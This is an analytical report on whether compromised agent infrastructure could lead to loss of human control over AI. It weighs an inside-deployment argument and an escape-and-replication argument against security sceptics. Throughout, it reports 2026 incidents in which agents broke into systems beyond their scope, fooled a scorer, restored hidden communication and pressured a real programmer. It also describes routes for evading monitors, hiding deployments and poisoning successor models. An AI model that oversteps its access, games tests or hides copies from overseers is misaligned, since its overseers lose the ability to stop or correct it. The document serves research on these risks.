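# Could Compromised Agent Infrastructure Lead to Loss of Control of AI?

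## Agents, their access and what loss of control means

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a task without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer email and query databases, and AI developers also use them to develop their next models. Agent infrastructure is the set of programs, passwords, software stores and computers through which an agent acts.

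AI safety researchers have long asked whether a model with aims its developers did not want could use such infrastructure to copy itself, acquire money and computers, or keep running against its operators' will. The question was mostly hypothetical for years, but it became less so in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an attack on its systems that OpenAI's own models had carried out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). How far such an incident bears on loss of control depends on how we define several loosely used terms, including "compromised".

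### A coding agent at work

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools such as a terminal, a browser and accounts on outside services. An explainer on Advance.hr compares the model to an engine and the agent to the whole vehicle, including the keys. A surrounding program, called a harness, gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model writes in reply, and returns the result so that the model can choose the next action. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls this loop "Ask → Act → Report" and dislikes it because a language model supplies the plans. He prefers systems such as Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and creates and evaluates its plans by other means. Because the model chooses an agent's steps as it goes, nobody can check them all in advance.

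Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why its delivery page loads slowly, fix the page, and try the fix on a test server. The agent works on a copy of the shop's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. To do the job, it also needs some connections outside the sandbox.

A tool server is a program that offers an agent actions such as reading mail or querying a database, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The shop's tool server lets the agent read bug reports and look up orders. The agent never receives the database password, because the tool server holds it and acts on the agent's requests. The shop trusts whoever wrote the tool server to make each action match its description, and the tool server relies on the agent to request only what the job requires. Any text the tool server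 returns goes into the model's input alongside the shop's instructions, including text that customers wrote in bug reports.

The agent gets ready-made software from a package repository, a store from which programmers and agents download components. It finds a component that calculates delivery dates faster and installs it, and the component then runs with whatever permissions the sandbox allows. The shop is now trusting the repository's operator, the people who maintain the component, and the people who maintain the other components it depends on. The shop has probably never heard of any of these maintainers.

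The agent also holds a token for the shop's cloud account. Like a password or key, a token is a credential, which proves to a system that its holder may use it. The agent can use the token to start the test server. Depending on the token's permissions, the agent might also be able to start fifty servers, read old backups or issue more tokens. The cloud provider checks that the token is valid but cannot tell whether the agent, an employee or a thief is presenting it. Security engineers try to limit the damage from misuse with the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task needs. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists that principle among the measures that organisations have begun to apply to agents.

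All of this depends on the shop's trust in the model and in the company that trained it. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British security think tank RUSI, defines trusting someone as giving them access to things we value, and an insider as a person who betrays that trust by exploiting the access or intending to. RUSI applies this idea to AI systems as well as to staff. By these definitions, the shop's agent could become an insider as soon as it receives the token.

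### Two meanings of "compromised"

In ordinary security usage, infrastructure is compromised when an outsider has taken control of part of it. This report calls that outside compromise. At the shop, an attacker might hide instructions in a bug report, tamper with a component in the package repository, or publish a malicious plugin (an add-on that agents load to gain new abilities). A model with no unwanted aims may still do harm because the attacker is steering it.

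"Compromise" can also describe cases with no outsider. The model uses the token the shop gave it to do something the shop never wanted, or it breaks out of its sandbox into systems nobody gave it access to. This report calls this compromise by the model.

NIST, the US standards agency, covers both outside compromise and compromise by the model in its request for advice on agent security. It lists risks from models that encounter hostile data, as in indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. It also lists risks from insecure models, such as those trained on poisoned data, and from models that damage security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs" by gaming their instructions or pursuing misaligned objectives. A poisoned model falls somewhere between the two categories, because an outsider planted the fault but the model acts on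 it without further steering.

The official use of "compromised" can confuse. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quotes the agency's concern that "the behavior of uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat". "Uncompromised" here means that no outsider has tampered with the model, but such a model could still compromise a great deal of infrastructure. It is clearer to use "compromised" only for infrastructure and to say separately who compromised it.

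The distinction affects what one can infer from an incident. If a criminal steals tokens through a malicious plugin, the theft is good evidence that the infrastructure is weak, but poor evidence of whether a model would exploit the same weakness unprompted. The two can also occur together, since a model with unwanted aims could exploit a weakness that a criminal had left open, and the provider's records might show only that a valid token was used.

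### One break-in, several explanations

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. Reward hacking is a narrower term for when a model gets a high score by a route that the makers of the task did not intend. The government notice uses a near-synonym, "specification gaming". Scheming means hiding misaligned aims from overseers in order to pursue them later, so it requires plans beyond the current task, which reward hacking does not.

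On Monday morning, an engineer at the shop reads the records and finds that the agent used an administrator's token, which nobody had given it, to enter the server that runs the shop's automated tests. Several different causes could have produced this same entry. The test server may have stopped responding, and the agent may have used the token because it was available and would help finish the job. In that case, the agent shared the shop's aim and only its means were misaligned. If the tests decided whether the task counted as complete and the agent went in to change them, it was reward hacking. If the agent sought a machine that would stay on after its task ended, reported a normal repair, and meant to use the machine later, it was scheming. The agent may also have followed an instruction that an outsider put in a bug report.

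To tell these apart, the engineer needs to know more than that the agent got in. What the agent did next would help, since an agent that was only trying to pass its tests has little use for the server afterwards. Any reasoning the model wrote down would also help, as would running the same task again with no score at stake. None of this is conclusive, especially if the model conceals its aims well.

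Experts who discuss real break-ins face the same difficulty. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had not gone rogue in July and that its way out "was to cheat, basically". A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* accepts that the models showed serious capability by linking several weaknesses across different systems, but says this is not evidence of intent. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because doing so raises their score, which fits the cheating explanation. It also reports that recent models appear to seek higher scores for their fellow agents. This complicates the explanation, because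 a group of agents that help one another to cheat could look, from outside, much like a group with a shared long-term plan.

The main definitions of loss of control are about whether anyone can still stop a model. Motive matters less for that than for predicting what the model will do next.

### When control is lost

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably stop, correct or remove an AI system. Definitions in the literature vary widely, even though California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already oblige developers to assess the risk. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes.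 The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, uses a stricter definition. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the report considers systems that operate outside *anyone's* control, which might happen if they learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that, according to the same report, regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

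The distinction between "the operator" and "anyone" matters in practice. If the shop cannot stop its agent but the cloud provider can close the account, only the operator has lost control.

Sources also disagree about whether loss of control is an end state or a gradual process. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), a researcher who worked on the think tank's report describes a gradual erosion of human oversight "that's already happening", and cites models in research settings that deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's description of loss of control as hypothetical. The stricter usage, which treats loss of control as an end state, seems better for judging incidents. Under it, an intrusion that staff notice and end within days is a serious security failure and possibly a warning, but it is not loss of control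 because people could still stop the system.

### Rogue deployments, internal and external

One way developers could lose control of a model is if copies of it run unmonitored. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as a deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. These are the measures the developer applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. They might include a weaker but trusted model that checks the stronger model's work for signs of trouble, and security around the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

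In an external rogue deployment, the model's weights leave the company by exfiltration (unauthorised copying). The model then runs on hardware the developer does not control, and whoever is in charge of it can train away its safety behaviour. In an internal rogue deployment, the model runs on the company's own computers without authorisation or monitoring.

Redwood's definition of a rogue deployment does not specify who is responsible for it. A model that does AI development on a machine holding its own weights could start an unmonitored copy of itself. An employee could do the same for personal gain or in a power struggle within the company, or could skip the safety steps out of laziness. Outside hackers who cannot get the weights out could run the model on the company's own machines and use it remotely. A rogue deployment can therefore involve a well-behaved model, and does not by itself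 amount to loss of control.

Redwood singles out starting an unmonitored copy because this takes far fewer actions than causing a catastrophe. It argues that a model not vastly more capable than people would have to take many suspicious actions to cause a catastrophe, and each would give the monitors a chance to catch it. Once an unmonitored copy is running, the monitors no longer see what it does. Redwood considers cases ranging from ten graphics processors for one hour to most of a data centre, and thinks that even the small case could give a model thousands of unrestricted steps in which to look for a more lasting foothold.

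A model could also cause a catastrophe without a rogue deployment. For example, it might fool its monitor with a powerful jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safeguards) or bias its advice too subtly for anyone to notice. In such cases, every safety measure would stay in place but fail, and the infrastructure need not be compromised.

Redwood suspects that the internal form is harder to prevent. Weights are very large files, so a limit on how much data can leave the building might be enough to expose a theft, whereas an internal copy requires no upload. This ranking depends on upload limits working as well as Redwood hopes. The internal form is easier to end, however, because the company knows where its data centre is and can, at great cost, shut it down. It cannot do the same to a copy on unknown hardware.

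### Breaking in, breaking out and escape

After the summer's incidents, phrases such as "rogue AI" and "broke out of containment" spread into general news coverage, often used as if they meant the same thing. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut wrote on 9 October 2026 that the first two had already happened and that the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

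Sourbut defines breaking in as gaining unauthorised access to a system by technical means or trickery. Anything on the internet is exposed to it in principle, and attackers with ingenuity or a little help can sometimes reach systems that their owners believe are isolated. Human criminals break into systems daily, which Sourbut estimates costs the world trillions of dollars a year, but Sourbut still considers the problem largely manageable. This is one reason to keep the types separate, since confusing break-ins with escapes could lead people to overreact to break-ins or do too little about escapes.

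Sourbut defines the types by what the system does, regardless of why, and one type can occur without the others. At the shop, an agent that escapes its sandbox and touches nothing else has broken out without breaking in. An agent that uses the administrator's token to enter the test server has broken in, perhaps without escaping its sandbox. Neither agent would have its own weights or a way to keep running after an engineer switched it off.

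### From access to loss of control

For compromised infrastructure to end in loss of control by way of a rogue deployment, roughly this would have to happen:

1. An agent has some access to begin with, such as the shop's cloud token.
2. It gains wider access than anyone meant it to have, through found credentials, a gap in the sandbox or a break-in elsewhere.
3. It reaches model weights that it can copy out, or company computers on which it can run a model unmonitored.
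4. The unauthorised copy achieves persistence, which means that it keeps its access after restarts, changed passwords and attempts at removal.
5. It grows, in copies or money or influence over the people and systems around it, until nobody can recall it.

Every agent has the initial access, so only the other four links in the chain are uncertain, and they are not independent. An agent skilled enough at intrusion to gain wider access would also be better able to reach weights and resist removal, and defenders who miss an early step may be badly placed to catch a later one. Multiplying separate guesses for each link could therefore give a figure that is much too low. If each link had a 50% chance of holding, for example, multiplying would give about 6% for the whole chain.

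The chain is also much shorter for some agents than for others. The shop's agent most likely uses a model that runs on the AI company's computers, so to copy its own weights it would have to break into that company, which is better defended than the shop. If the shop runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, the agent has no need to steal them, and the main difficulty is finding hardware and keeping it. An agent that does research inside an AI company may have access to its own weights and a large supply of processors as part of its job, so it could start at the third link without breaking into anything.

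## Two arguments that compromised infrastructure could lead to loss of control

There are two main arguments that compromised agent infrastructure could lead to loss of control. In the inside argument, agents gain a hidden foothold in the company that built them and gain influence as the company relies on them more. In the escape argument, a model escapes, earns enough money to cover its costs and spreads across other people's computers. Both start with an agent that has gained more access than anyone intended. They differ in whether the agent then runs unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers or takes its weights elsewhere.

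### The inside argument

Ajeya Cotra made the inside argument in an essay in August 2026. Cotra studies loss-of-control risks at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and had just helped to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. A longer version came in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Laid out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

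1. Agents working inside an AI company have some goal that extra, unmonitored agents would help them reach, and they will break rules to get that help.
2. They obtain permissions that let them start such agents on the company's own computers.
3. They keep the new agents hidden by disabling or misleading the tools and people that would find them.
4. The hidden deployment outlasts the task that prompted it, and comes to work at maintaining and enlarging itself.
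5. It draws in the new models that the company trains.
6. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its research and operations to those models, and governments and militaries come to depend on them.

If all six hold, the hidden agents end up controlling the company and the development of future AI. Cotra thinks they might then be able to seize hard power, meaning the power to coerce people physically.

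The goal in the first premise can be petty. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Each agent also had a fixed computing budget, so the group kept looking for members that had nearly used up their budgets to run risky experiments for everyone else. An unmonitored deployment would have removed that limit. Cotra imagines the agents starting a second colony only to find ways for the first to cheat. None of them would need to have power as a goal in itself. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same things, such as money, computers and freedom from interruption, because these help with almost any goal.

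The second premise is mostly about permissions. Employees at AI companies start new agents all the time, so an agent with an employee's credentials could too. Cotra believes the agents she studied lacked the necessary permissions, but that a later group, which gained administrator access to the computers it ran on, may have had them. The risk also depends on how a company's models do their work. Redwood Research considers the problem serious if models do a lot of research with direct access to their own weights, which suggests that a company could reduce the risk by giving its models a narrower interface.

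The agents' behavior seems to count against the third premise, concealment, but Cotra suspects they behaved that way because of their circumstances. The July agents hardly thought about human overseers, and the later group was so conspicuous after gaining administrator access that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut it down. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check their work, so they put great effort into fooling it. If they had read that people would check their work, Cotra thinks they might have put the same effort into fooling people, for instance by watching staff messages for signs of alarm and adjusting the pace of their activity in response. She sees no reason to think this would be harder than what they did.

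Cotra also expects signs of sabotage to be easy to miss. She and her colleagues relied heavily on an AI model to read the agents' records, and it made many mistakes. If a hidden deployment had tampered with that model to make it overlook the worst evidence, the investigators might have mistaken the gaps for ordinary errors.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) contains evidence on both sides of this premise. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read the equivalent of those notes. Future models could hide their plans much more easily if they could plan without writing anything legible,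 a possibility that also worries Cotra.

For the fifth premise, Cotra describes two ways the hidden agents could recruit a new model. They could contact it and tell it how to join, or, with deeper access, poison its training data to make it loyal to them. Redwood has a related concern, that a model might need only a few suspicious actions to sabotage its successor's alignment. This is the most compelling exception Redwood has heard of to its general expectation that a model would need a great many such actions to cause a catastrophe.

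The sixth premise requires no misbehaviour, because companies are voluntarily handing AI research to AI models to move faster. If this leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace, a small hidden deployment could, in Cotra's phrase, "hitch a ride" on it. She imagines a foothold of between 100 and 10,000 agents, few enough that their computing use might go unnoticed. Slower progress would give people more chances to notice the deployment, but Cotra doubts that taking twice as long would guarantee that anyone did.

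### What Cotra forecast

Cotra's essay contains two estimates that are easy to confuse. The first is that, compared with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This scale runs from a single agent that edits a test so that it passes, or opens an answer file it was not supposed to see, to agents that take over an AI company and then everything else. Cotra judged that the agents in the July incident were far along this scale in their numbers, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness.

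Cotra's 50% is an impression of how far behaviour has changed, not a probability of takeover, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that distance. Someone could accept every fact in the investigation and still place the incident a tenth of the way along, particularly if they think the step from cheating on a test to wanting lasting control is the largest. Her comparison does convey how much behaviour changed in half a year. She worries that another jump of the same size could give agents a reason to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going.

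Cotra's second estimate is that frontier agents, the most capable ones, will probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she added that this assumes companies do not dramatically improve their security. She also said that it might already be possible, and that she lacked the expertise and visibility to say how hard it would be at a given company.

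Cotra's forecast covers the second and third premises, that agents would be able to start a rogue deployment and keep it hidden. She gave no date for the other premises. Redwood calls a rogue deployment an "instrumental" catastrophe, an event that makes a final catastrophe likely and much harder to prevent. Some early readers thought Cotra was predicting a takeover in six months, and one objected that most of the possible means, from nuclear weapons to biological agents, would not be available so soon. She expanded the passage on 30 August in response to questions.

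Earlier findings from METR also make the forecast more plausible. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. Cotra's six months is therefore her estimate of how long it will take agents to progress from being able to start a rogue deployment to being able to hide it and keep it running.

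### The escape argument

The escape argument is older and owes much of its current form to METR. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) in July 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined a system capable of ARA as one that can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights on new machines and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

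Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left a model's ability to steal its own weights off the list, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else had leaked or stolen the weights. ARA therefore tested what a model could do once its weights were out, however that happened. The agents they tested, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, completed only the easiest of twelve related tasks.

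They cared about this threshold because crossing it would change how developers have to estimate risk. A developer that controls a model can limit how many copies run and can switch them off. Once copies are spreading on their own, Kinniment and colleagues argued, risk estimates have to account for what the model could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies might fine-tune themselves or train more capable successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail and ransomware (which locks a victim's files until they pay) could do serious damage at that scale.

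*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, another 2023 document from an ARC Evals researcher, turned the idea into a more precise test. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and a little money. It passes if it can pay for and create replicas of itself, and become plausibly resilient to people who try to stop it. The test is deliberately lenient. For example, it assumes that a system that can go from one copy to a few can also go from a few to many. That is sensible for a safety test, since a system that fails even on lenient terms is probably not a danger of this kind, but it makes passing weak evidence that a real population would grow large.

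The full escape argument has these premises:

1. The weights of a capable model end up outside its developer's control because the model copies them out, a thief takes them, someone leaks them or the developer publishes them.
2. A running copy earns or steals at least enough to cover its costs.
3. It uses the money to rent or buy more computers, or breaks into computers and uses them for free.
4. It installs working copies on them, and the copies adapt when something goes wrong.
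5. The copies are hidden or scattered well enough that nobody can shut them all down.
6. The population grows, in numbers or ability, until it can do great harm or overpower attempts to contain it.

Much depends on the second premise. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a 2024 essay that makes the argument in a strong form, asks whether a model can keep earning enough to cover the hourly price of the processor it runs on. If it earns slightly more, growth could be very fast. Suppose that a copy costs $10 an hour to run and earns $12, and that a new copy takes a day to set up. Every five copies could then pay for one more each day. At that rate of 20% a day, a single copy would become more than 50,000 in two months. If each copy earned $9 instead, the population would die out once its savings were gone.

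No real population could keep up that rate for long, because it would run out of customers, victims or available processors. The essay predicts that the number of copies would level off. A commenter on it pointed out that companies can run profitable agents too. These would compete for the same work and rent the same processors, which would lower earnings and raise costs until an escaped model had little money left to keep itself running. This is a good objection if the model does honest freelance work, but a weaker one if it steals money or hijacks computers, because law-abiding companies do not compete for those. The escape argument therefore seems to rely more on crime than the phrase "make money" suggests.

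The fifth premise rests on how hard it is to remove something that has many copies and no owner. *We might be dropping the ball* argues that even rebooting every major cloud provider would not be enough, since the population needs to survive in only one place to spread again. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly describes the lack of a "single off switch". Organisations that use agents can do little about this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a few measures, such as caps on an agent's spending and on the number of copies, but notes that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the systems a population might reach.

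According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), selection would then make the population of copies harder to remove, even if no copy intended this, because copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference would outcompete the others. *We might be dropping the ball* puts a 60% probability on an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control once a model can fully adapt, which includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. Because that figure is conditional on the model already having the hardest abilities, it is not an estimate of how likely escape is.

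### From a benchmark to a threat model

AI companies took up the idea quickly. Anthropic's variant put more weight on offensive skills such as exploiting software weaknesses and deceiving people. Past versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability to track and guard against. METR returned to the subject in 2024 with a post on "rogue replication", the name many writers now use for the whole scenario.

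However, not everyone who worked on ARA thought it was among the most important threats. The first commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* argues that researchers introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than other dangerous abilities and roughly tracked them. A model that could not manage ARA would probably not be dangerous in other ways either. The commenter adds that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2023 paper, regretted how far people had come to treat ARA as a threat in its own right.

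The same commenter considers escape a smaller threat than the subversion of important institutions, at least for models that are not far beyond human ability. Escaped copies would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade detection. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, but with far less computing power. If they grew enough to spend large sums of money, they would also have to fool the police. Meanwhile, people would deliberately give millions of other models, some of them perhaps misaligned, access to very sensitive work. The commenter makes an exception for superintelligent systems, which could overcome all of these obstacles.

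Others in the discussion defended a more modest version of the escape argument. They thought rogue models of about human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted effort, because processors are widely available and a population could split into many independent groups. But one of them declined to claim that such models could take over, or even obtain 5% of the world's AI processors. Another suggested that if the world ever tried to slow down AI development, powerful models already at large might make the attempt perhaps 20% less likely to work. This indirect harm seems to me one of the better reasons to care about escape, because it applies even if the escaped models never get near the frontier.

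Two years later, Cotra reached a similar ranking. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents might well set up deployments outside the company too, but that internal ones seemed the most likely to lead to a takeover. The AI companies have the most capable models and a huge pool of computing power, which is much easier to reach from inside than from what she called the "hardscrabble world of the outside".

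Public forecasts of escape have nevertheless become more urgent. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario written in response to *AI 2027*, had self-replicating rogue models spreading from mid-2026. That now looks too early, since Sourbut judged in October that full escape was still hypothetical. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents could seize control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. According to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), he had in mind a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The timescale resembles Cotra's, but the forecasts are about different events. A botnet could do enormous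 damage without access to an AI company, and agents hiding inside one company need not touch the wider internet.

### What each argument needs

| | Inside argument | Escape argument |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company's own copy, left where it is | A stolen, leaked or openly released copy |
| Computers | A small share of the company's | Outside machines, with more for every new copy |
| Money | None, since the company pays the bills | A steady income or free use of hijacked machines |
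| Concealment | From one company's staff and monitors, possibly for many months | From cloud providers and police in many places, though only some copies must survive |
| Better models | Each new model the company trains | Self-improvement, or another theft or release |
| Who could end it | The company, if it finds out | Probably no single organisation |

In the inside argument, loss of control takes far fewer resources but depends entirely on one company not noticing. The escape argument requires much more to go right at the start, and each new copy of the AI makes the loss of control harder to reverse.

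An escaped population of AI copies could start much more easily from an openly released model. The model would not need to be misaligned, because a person could launch the first copy on purpose. But open models are usually less capable than the best internal ones, so the population would start out less capable than the systems defenders could use against it.

The arguments also lead to different kinds of loss of control. A scattered population of agents that nobody can remove would already count as loss of control, even if the agents only committed petty fraud, because people could no longer reliably stop them. The inside argument leads to a much worse outcome, but for most of the process the company could still stop the agents if it knew about them.

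The inside argument is weakest at its fourth premise, that a hidden deployment would outlast its original task and start working to preserve itself. The July agents give this premise some support. They passed unfinished projects on to one another, and a later group built on a different model found the old message board and continued the work. But they were still trying to beat a test. METR reported in mid-2026, before the attack, that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Cotra answers that a rogue deployment would evolve, as the habits and instructions that keep it running crowd out the rest. That could happen, but the deployment would have to survive long enough for selection to work, and agents whose only goal is to pass a test have little reason to keep it running after the test is over.

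The weakest premise of the escape argument is the sixth, that a surviving population of copies would become powerful. A model of roughly human ability might be able to earn enough money to keep running and avoid removal. Catching up with companies that have far more processors and keep training better models would be much harder. Selection would favour copies that are good at surviving, but it would not by itself supply the computing power to train a stronger model.

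Help from inside an AI company could make up for some of that weakness. A hidden internal deployment might send out the weights of newer models, so the outside copies would not have to improve on their own. Outside models could also help agents inside the company without any theft of weights. Cotra suggests that those agents might run openly released models elsewhere and instruct them to help the agents inside.

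## The argument that these are ordinary security failures

Many computer security professionals think both arguments rest on a misreading of what happened in 2026. In their view, AI companies built hacking tools, tested them in badly isolated environments and did not watch them closely enough. They see these as familiar security failures with familiar remedies, and think the failures provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of AI.

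The sceptics are talking about a handful of incidents, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught agents trying to deceive real people online. The sceptics disagree about how worrying AI is in general, but they tend to make the same four claims about these incidents.

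### Assigned tasks and no aims of their own

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell sees the incidents as reward hacking, an old fault in machine learning, by systems built to find software flaws. Before these incidents, the blog Computational Complexity (2025) argued that goal-oriented behaviour in an AI is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency.

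*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) gives a philosophical version of this claim. It calls language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever course of action their input has started. It argues that a person whose plan keeps failing can ask whether the plan still makes sense, and that this ability makes the plan the person's own. A language model cannot do this, the essay claims, so it has no goals of its own to go rogue with. The essay also finds a contradiction in the classic fear of an AI that pursues a harmless request until it ruins everyone, because a mind general enough to do that would also be general enough to see that the request had become absurd.

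Some of this disagreement is about what "goes rogue" means. Veiga uses it for any agent that acts beyond the task it was asked to perform, which several agents plainly did. The sceptics mean an agent with its own agenda, which is a much stronger claim. But people could also lose control of a system that resists being stopped while pursuing a goal someone else gave it. An agent might hide from a monitor or keep a machine running simply because its task is unfinished. If Archer is right, this could be even more likely, since a model that cannot question its plan would not question a plan that involved getting round an engineer. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that OpenAI's agents were only trying to win a test, but adds, "Benign intent did not limit the impact."

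How the agents responded to limits is therefore more informative than where their goal came from. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* agrees that no model went rogue, but reports that OpenAI's model appears to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that when OpenAI staff unknowingly wiped the message board the agents were using, the agents had another way to communicate within two days. Platformer explains that the agents could already work out the answers to their test before they attacked Hugging Face, and that they carried on to fool the scorer.

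Nobody had asked the agents to tamper with the scorer, so Mitchell's summary is incomplete. Misra could still reply that the agents were seeking a high score, as training had taught them to do. The sceptics are probably right about where the behaviour came from, but that does not show how far agents would go if the obstacle to a high score were a person rather than a scorer.

### Safeguards off and networks open

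The test conditions were unusual. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were working with reduced guardrails in what was supposed to be a "highly isolated" environment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally stop models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

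Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, described the Hugging Face attack to Ortutay as negligence. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that the incidents began differently. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin told Scientific American. If that is right, we can learn little from the incidents about an online shop's coding agent, which would normally run with its developer's filters on.

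AISI's own findings are the best evidence that ordinary security failures are not the whole explanation. The institute said it had misconfigured some runs in ways that may have made the task harder. But *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that this did not fully explain what the agents did, because some went out of bounds even when they had a legitimate way to finish. Turning off a filter allows a model to attack its assigned target, but it does not instruct the model to invent false identities and press a real programmer to accept malicious code, as one agent did.

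Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, adds that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, and that they have not managed to get rid of it despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so. However, five of the seven models AISI tested took no out-of-scope actions.

The unusual conditions are also more common inside an AI company, because someone there has to run the most capable models without filters to find out what they can do. The inside argument is about those same models. So the second claim is reassuring about the shop, but much less so about the companies where a rogue deployment would matter most.

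### Old techniques and old defences

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The agents exploited a flaw, stole credentials and used them to reach further systems, as human intruders have done for decades. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar recommends three long-established defences, namely blocking whole classes of attack instead of rushing to patch each flaw, guarding credentials closely, and leaving fewer paths between sensitive systems and the internet. The attack was also easy to notice, and existing detection tools caught it. Anthropic's cases needed even less skill. McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the models exploited common weaknesses such as poor passwords and reused credentials.

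Other practitioners agree. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* describes a panel where one of the institute's instructors, Joshua Wright, said he had found no new techniques in the Hugging Face attack. The agents mixed clever moves with baffling ones, such as repeating the same action many times, and Wright judged them well below the best human attackers. Goncalves De Oliviera's commentary for Henley Business School, *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, tells companies to look again at their permissions and passwords.

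Some security firms had dealt with the problem before it made the news. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin recalls that an agent in a basic exercise tried to break out of its host machine because the answer might be on the system behind it. Peña's team then added guardrails and rules of engagement. Another practitioner in the same article says the big companies' "fear-mongering" is causing a "collective eye roll".

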